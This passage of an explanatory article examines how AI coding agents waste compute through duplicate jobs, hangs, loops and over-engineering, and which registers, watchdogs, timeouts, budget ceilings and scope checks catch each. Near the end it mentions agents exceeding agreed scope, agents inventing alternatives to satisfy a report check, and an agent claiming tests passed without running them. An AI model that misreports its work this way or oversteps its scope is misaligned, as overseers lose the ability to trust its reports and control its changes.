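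Suppose a company makes 100 such runs, of which 60 would succeed. If early stopping saves half the cost of the 40 failures but loses three successes, it saves $43.60, or about $14.50 per lost success. An engineer paid $90 an hour would have to replace each lost result in under ten minutes, or the rule would lose money. The engineer could rerun the lost tasks, but would first have to find them among all the runs that the rule had stopped. Telling agents that they may stop carries a similar risk. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, agents that were told this left more real bugs unfixed.

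The harness could instead pause the run and ask a person. If it pauses 22 of the failures and the three successful runs, and each review takes two minutes, the reviews cost $75 in staff time, more than the $43.60 they save in tokens even if the reviewer is always right. The reviews break even when a run costs $3.75. For the 80-round run at $5.96, they would save about $119 in tokens for the same $75, without losing the three successes.

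## Which limits and checks catch the waste

Agents judge their own progress poorly, but many useful limits don't depend on their judgment. An ordinary program can check whether a job is already running, whether its step count has changed and how much a run has cost, without calling a model. Each kind of waste produces different signs, so a check that catches one kind usually misses the others. For example, a token limit won't stop a hung job that uses no tokens.

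| Failure | What a program can detect | Control | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate job | A live job with the same code, settings and data | A register that refuses a second entry | The same work under a different description |
| Hang | A step count that has stopped rising | A watchdog outside the agent | A job that runs normally with a wrong setting |
| Loop | Repeated actions or rising cost | Ceilings on steps, retries and spending | Varied attempts that stay below the ceiling |
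| Over-engineering | Files or lines beyond the agreed scope | Plan approval and a limit on change size | Needless code within the limit |

### One entry per job

A job register is a list of running jobs that the harness stores outside the agent's context, where compaction can't erase it. Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* describes one for Docker's agent software. The agent gets an ID as soon as it starts a background job. It can list all jobs with their status and running time, or stop a job and any processes it started. For a job that should end by itself, such as a long build, the agent can ask for a message on completion instead of checking repeatedly.

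A register of jobs helps only if agents check it before launching one. But two agents can check at the same moment, find no copy of the job and both start it. To prevent this, looking up the job and entering it must be a single operation that rejects a second entry with the same key. The key should identify the work, for example by combining the code version, settings and dataset. If the key includes the start time, every launch looks new. Using only the script's name would block a legitimate run with a different learning rate. An agent that deliberately repeats an experiment to measure random variation can add a run number to the key.

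A register of running jobs becomes outdated when a job crashes before its end is recorded. To keep crashed subagents from occupying slots forever, the agent software OpenClaw stops counting a subagent with no recorded end as active after two hours, or after its configured timeout plus a short grace period if that is longer. But the rule depends only on age, so a subagent that is still working after the deadline also drops out of the count, and another agent could start the same work.

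Claude Code has a stricter rule for dynamic workflows, which are scripts that coordinate many subagents. According to Anthropic, if a user stops a workflow and asks to run it again, Claude Code blocks the relaunch until every agent from the stopped run has exited.

Harnesses also limit how many agents run at once. OpenClaw's default is eight subagents, and mcp.directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel* says a Claude Code workflow can run 16 agents at a time and 1,000 per run. In *What is maximum sub agent creation limit?*, on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, He_Ro reported errors after trying to create more than 40 subagents. A reply explained that Cursor sets no fixed limit, but that launching so many together overwhelms the process that hosts them. Limiting the number of agents doesn't limit the jobs they start. Sixteen agents can still put 16 training runs on one graphics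 card, so an expensive machine needs its own limit on jobs.

### Timeouts and what they leave running

In the earlier example, one job became three after a timeout returned an ambiguous error. Claude Code now usually avoids this. According to Anthropic's tools reference, a blocking command can run for two minutes by default and ten at most. When the time runs out, Claude Code normally moves the command to the background and gives the model the task ID and output location, which show that the first copy is still running.

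Background commands have a separate time limit in unattended sessions, such as cloud sessions and automated test pipelines. The default is usually 30 minutes, and the model can request up to two hours. Either limit would stop a six-hour training job that is running properly, so someone has to raise the limit beforehand. When a person works in a local terminal session, background commands have no time limit, so a job that hangs after the person goes home can occupy the machine until morning.

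When Claude Code stops a command for exceeding its background limit, it gives the model the reason. But when commands exceed its optional memory cap on Linux, the operating system kills one of them, and the result doesn't mention the cap. A model could easily treat this as a random crash and run the same command again.

A timeout also has to stop everything the command started. On Linux, a script can launch the job in a new session, which gives the job and its child processes a shared group number, and later signal the whole group:

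```bash
setsid python -u train.py > run.log 2>&1 &
job=$!

# when the watchdog decides to stop the job:
kill -TERM -- "-$job"    # ask the whole group to exit
sleep 30
kill -KILL -- "-$job"    # force out anything that remains
```

The minus sign before the number sends the signal to the whole group instead of a single process. A program that creates its own group does not receive it, so a container that holds all the processes is safer for unfamiliar code.

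### Eight Copilot streams and a failed timeout

*When gtimeout Doesn't* is an operator's account of running GitHub's Copilot agent in rounds of eight parallel streams. The standard utility gtimeout was supposed to end any stream after 90 minutes. In four of 28 rounds, at least one stream ran past that limit, and a separate program that ran every ten minutes found it.

| Round | Streams past the limit | Processor use | Time past the limit | Outcome |
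|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 1 | High | 37 minutes | Left to finish |
| 114 | 1 | 0% | 2 minutes | Killed |
| 119 | 3 | 0% | 5 minutes | Killed |
| 124 | 1 | 0% | 6 minutes | Killed |

The post's summary gives four stuck streams and four kills, but its table shows five kills in three rounds, plus a slow stream that was still working. A functioning timeout would have killed that slow stream, which is a good reason to check activity as well as elapsed time.

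The operator thinks gtimeout's stop signal could not take effect while a process was blocked on a dead network connection. This is doubtful because the scheduled check ended the stuck processes with the same type of signal, and gtimeout also failed on the busy stream in round 107. The post reports no test of the explanation.

The operator's estimate of the lost time, about ten minutes per affected round or 1 percent of the total, is too low because it counts only the wait after the 90-minute limit had passed. In round 114, seven streams finished after 20 minutes, but the system could not merge the results until minute 93, so the hang delayed the round by 73 minutes. If the other two stuck rounds lost about 70 minutes each, the three hangs would have wasted roughly three and a half hours. That is a quarter of the roughly 14 hours that all 28 rounds took, at an average of 30 minutes each.

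A check for idle streams from minute 30 onwards could have recovered most of it. But a healthy stream that is waiting for a model's reply also uses almost no processor time, so the program would need to find a stream idle several times in a row before killing it. The account shows that an outside check can catch a hang that a timeout misses, but it comes from one operator and has no comparison rounds without the check.

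### How long to tolerate silence

A watchdog needs a signal that changes only when the work advances. A separate timer that writes "still running" every minute shows only that the timer works. A step number written by the training loop is much better, although it would not have revealed that a linter kept changing the learning rate in the overnight job.

The watchdog also needs a silence threshold, which is how long a job can go without writing to its log before the watchdog acts. Eight graphics cards at $3 an hour each cost $24 an hour, so a ten-hour hang wastes $240. A 15-minute threshold cuts that to $6. But it also kills a healthy job that writes to its log every 20 minutes, before the job reaches its first log line, and relaunching the job with the same threshold has the same result.

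For a group of jobs, let *H* be the number that hang and *r* the price of the machine per minute. Let *K*(*T*) be the number of healthy jobs that stay silent for longer than *T*, and *L* the value of the work that a wrongly killed job loses. The total cost is

cost(*T*) = *H* × *r* × *T* + *K*(*T*) × (*L* + *r* × *T*).

A longer threshold makes each hang more expensive but reduces the number of healthy jobs killed.

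Suppose a team runs 100 six-hour jobs at 40 cents a minute, and five hang. Another 25 are healthy but pause once, perhaps to evaluate the model. Twenty of these pause for 20 minutes, four for 50 minutes and one for 100 minutes. The pauses begin three hours into the run on average, so *L* is $72 if no progress is saved. If each job saves its progress every ten minutes, the average loss is five minutes of work, or $2.

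| Threshold | Cost of the five hangs | Healthy jobs killed | Total, no saved progress | Total, progress saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $30 | 25 | $1,980 | $230 |
| 30 minutes | $60 | 5 | $480 | $130 |
| 60 minutes | $120 | 1 | $216 | $146 |
| 2 hours | $240 | 0 | $240 | $240 |
| 10 hours | $1,200 | 0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

The totals leave out the work the hung jobs lose, which is the same at every threshold. They also assume that a wrongly killed job gets a longer threshold on its next attempt.

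Without saved progress, the best of these thresholds is 60 minutes, and the 15-minute threshold costs more than leaving every hang alone for ten hours. Saving progress makes 30 minutes the best choice and cuts the total from $216 to $130. These numbers depend on the invented pauses, so a team would have to base its own threshold on the longest silences in its healthy runs, plus a margin. Making the job report more often is better still, because it allows a short threshold without more false alarms.

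Claude Code aborts a subagent after ten minutes without new streaming output and reports the stall to the parent, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*. The timer restarts whenever output arrives, so it can catch a dead connection but not a subagent that keeps writing useless text.

### A supervision procedure

The following procedure combines these checks for one expensive job.

1. Agree on the result, the files the agent may change, and a ceiling for time and money.
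2. Build the job's key and try to enter it in the register. If the register refuses, use the existing job.
3. Start the job in its own process group. Record the machine, group number, log, save folder and silence threshold.
4. Have a watchdog read the step number every minute. It wakes the agent only when the job ends, goes silent for too long or reaches a ceiling.
5. After a silence of *T*, measure processor and graphics-card use twice, a minute apart. If the job is idle, stop the whole group and confirm that no process remains. If it is busy, extend the threshold once and record the delay.
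6. Give the agent the reason for the stop and the last lines of the log. If it finds a likely temporary cause, it may relaunch the job once, from the last save and under the same register entry.
7. If the job stalls again, leave it stopped and ask a person.

Suppose an agent starts a job of 10,800 training steps at 22:00 on the eight graphics cards. At 30 steps a minute, the job should finish at 04:00. It saves every ten minutes and has a threshold of 30 minutes. At 23:30, another agent tries to register the same experiment. The register rejects the second entry and returns the ID of the first, so the experiment isn't run twice.

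At 01:07, the job freezes at step 5,610 while waiting for a data server. After half an hour without a new step, the watchdog measures the job's activity at 01:37 and 01:38 and finds it idle. It stops the job's process group and confirms at 01:39 that every process has exited. The agent reads the log, finds that the data server is responding again, and relaunches the job at 01:45 from step 5,400, saved at 01:00.

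The remaining 5,400 steps take three hours, so the job finishes at 04:45. The stall has wasted 45 minutes and $18. If nobody had looked until 08:00, the frozen job would have held the machines for almost seven hours and cost $165, and the result would have arrived at about 11:00. A second freeze at step 5,610 would point to a fault in the code or data, and step 7 would prevent repeated relaunches that fail at the same place.

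The watchdog can be a short script, which also saves the tokens the model would use for polling. It has to run outside the agent so that a blocking command can't hold it up.

### Catching loops

An agent in a loop stays active, so a watchdog that checks only for inactivity will miss it. To detect loops, the harness can compare each action with earlier ones. *The Coding Agent Failure Taxonomy*, a third-party article about Codex, recommends retrying with a more targeted prompt when an agent produces the same code change twice in a row, and halting if the same change appears a third time.

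This rule doesn't catch an agent that alternates between two repairs, each of which breaks the test the other fixed, because no two consecutive changes match. To catch this, the article recommends checking whether the set of failing tests switches back and forth over three or more rounds. But its sample script for blocking such changes would miss the problem, because it compares only the number of failing tests with a baseline, and that number stays at one if repairing test A breaks test B.

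Retry limits can multiply. If the model requests an operation three times, the harness calls the tool three times per request, and the tool makes three attempts per call, one failure can lead to 27 attempts. It is safer to allow retries in only one of these places and have the others pass on the error.

An agent that varies its attempts can get past all these checks, so it also needs a ceiling with a clearly defined unit. *The Coding Agent Failure Taxonomy* includes a sample setting that limits a Codex goal to 500,000 tokens but doesn't specify which tokens count. If the history resent each round counts, the earlier 40-round example would reach the ceiling in round 14, at a cost of about 58 cents, but if only output counts, the same ceiling would allow 1,000 rounds.

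Claude Code can cap turns and spending, but according to Anthropic's *CLI reference*, both caps work only in print mode, in which a script runs the agent without a conversation. Turns are unlimited by default. The spending cap covers subagents, and Claude Code stops any still running in the background when spending reaches the cap. Because Claude Code relies on its own cost estimate and spending can exceed the cap, Anthropic advises users to set it below their actual limit. The spending count also restarts at zero when a user resumes a conversation. If a watchdog restarts a run ten times with a $5 cap, total spending could therefore exceed $50 unless the watchdog keeps its own total.

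### Alerts and hard ceilings in the cloud

Unlike an alert, which only reports spending, a hard ceiling blocks the next request. Microsoft's *The Economics of Agent Optimization* explains that budgets on its Azure cloud use billing data, so they respond only after the money is spent, which is too late to stop a loop like the accounting agent's.

Azure can also limit tokens at the gateway that every model request passes through. Microsoft's *llm-token-limit policy* sets a rate per minute, a quota for a period from an hour to a year, or both. Once a caller exceeds the limit, the gateway rejects further requests. This stops an agent regardless of the model's output, but it doesn't catch everything.

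The gateway can count the tokens a request used only when the response returns. Suppose 100,000 tokens remain in a daily quota and ten agents at once each send a request that will use 200,000. If the gateway doesn't estimate prompt sizes in advance, it can admit all ten, which together use two million tokens, and block only later requests. Each gateway also keeps its own count, so two regional gateways with a quota of one million tokens each can admit two million in total.

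Tokens are a poor measure of money too, since an Opus 5.5 output token costs 100 times as much as a cache-read token. Microsoft acknowledges that a token quota doesn't correspond to a stable dollar amount and plans to add dollar budgets. A token limit also can't stop a loop of expensive calls to another service. Microsoft describes how these limits work but reports no measurements of the waste they prevent.

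A budget alert can trigger a cutoff. In a setup that Microsoft describes on its community site, the alert starts a script that disables the Azure OpenAI service, and a person must run another script to restore it. The alert still arrives late because it depends on tracked costs. The cutoff also blocks any properly working agents that share the service with the faulty one.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends checking the budget before each call, with separate limits for one cycle of the agent's loop, one task and one day. It advises companies to enforce these limits outside the agent's loop, where a manipulated prompt can't change them. It also recommends slowing requests as a daily budget runs low and reserving cutoffs for individual runaway sessions. AWS offers this as design advice, without test results. Slowing an agent can raise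 the total cost when it is using expensive rented machines. If a 40-minute run on the $24-an-hour cluster takes twice as long, the extra rent is $16, far more than the $2.18 the run might cost in tokens.

### Keeping the work when a ceiling stops the run

A limit can cut off a run that is about to succeed. With a $2 limit, the $2.18 run would stop in round 38 of 40. If the harness discards the work, starting over brings the total to about $4.20, while the last rounds would have cost only about 15 cents.

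Stopping an agent costs much less if its progress is saved. If its edits remain on disk, along with a note on what it has tried and what remains to be done, a new session might start with 20,000 tokens of notes and code. If that session needs five rounds to finish, it would cost about 30 cents. The harness can warn the agent at, say, 80 percent of the ceiling so that it has time to write the note. In Claude Code, a subagent that reaches its turn limit returns its result marked as partial, and the main agent can resume it. A workflow that reaches the usage limit of a Claude subscription can pause and continue after the limit resets.

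Saving a job's progress costs money if the job has to pause for it. In the example of the 100 training jobs, saving reduced the cost of hangs and false alarms by $86. If the five hung jobs freeze after three hours on average, saving also preserves about $350 of their work. The total benefit is $4.36 per job, or 11 minutes of machine time. With 36 saves in six hours, saving is worthwhile only if each save pauses the job for less than about 18 seconds.

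Heffner (2026), in *Stop Babysitting Your Agent Swarms*, illustrates how a watchdog and saved results could work together in Claude Code. A workflow checks 300 configuration files in batches of 16, and an agent freezes at around file 180. After 25 minutes, the watchdog, a loop outside the workflow, finds no progress and relaunches the run. The new run reuses the saved results for the finished files and ends with 297 files checked and three reported as dropped. This example isn't evidence that the watchdog rescued a real run.

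Recovery might also repeat more work than he suggests. When Claude Code relaunches a workflow, it reruns any agent that failed and every agent that started after it, including those that finished. If one of the dropped files had been number 20, a relaunch at file 180 would repeat about 160 files. Heffner acknowledges that moving on from a hung agent doesn't free its slot, and that a budget can run out partway through a batch.

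Restarting a single agent has risks too. If a workflow agent stalls, Claude Code restarts it from the same prompt, without the record of the first attempt. The new attempt could therefore repeat an action from the first, such as launching a training job, unless a register blocks the duplicate. Files that the first attempt changed stay changed, and its tokens still count toward the run's total.

### Limits on scope

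Zhu and colleagues ran controlled tests of instructions about scope, as did Gloaguen and colleagues. The Copilot operator's account and Heffner's article include no comparable tests of watchdogs, and the product documentation describes what its controls do but gives no figures for the savings.

A written scope can name the files the agent may change, the expected size of the change and the condition for stopping. *The Coding Agent Failure Taxonomy* suggests putting such rules in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for Codex, for example by restricting a task to one folder. The model may still fail to follow a rule in its context, but a harness can enforce the scope by comparing the agent's changes with it.

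For the age check described earlier, the user might allow one file and five added lines. The inflated version would exceed both limits, but a simple check that relies on `git diff`, the usual command for listing changes in Git, could miss this. The command leaves out new files that Git isn't tracking yet, so it would show only the four lines added to the existing file, which is within the limits. The check has to count new files separately.

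An agent that exceeds a size limit should pause for approval, because a large change can be necessary. Renaming a widely used function may affect 40 files without adding any complexity. Staying within the limit also doesn't show that a change is useful, even if it is only five lines long.

Reviewing the plan catches some unwanted work before the agent does it. Claude Code can show the planned phases of a workflow and let the user approve, comment on or cancel them. It never asks for this review in print mode, where nobody is watching. If users turn on a setting called ultracode, Claude plans a workflow for every substantive task and may turn one request into several workflows. Anthropic notes that this uses more tokens and takes longer.

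Checks at the end of a task come too late to save the tokens, but they can spare a reviewer some work. In *What Actually Breaks When You Run AI Agents Unsupervised*, Crosley (2026) uses scripts that won't let an agent finish until its report contains certain evidence. The agent has to show that it chose the simplest working solution by naming the alternatives it rejected and explaining why. This might discourage over-engineering, or the agent might invent alternatives to satisfy the script. Crosley's evidence comes from more than 500 of his own sessions, which he classified alone and without a comparison group.

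A text check can be easy to fool. Crosley warns that an agent can report "14 tests passed, 0 failed" without running any tests, but the search pattern in one of his scripts would accept that sentence. He also recommends rerunning the tests independently, which is much harder to fool. A script that refuses to let an agent stop can itself create a loop, so it needs a limit on refusals.
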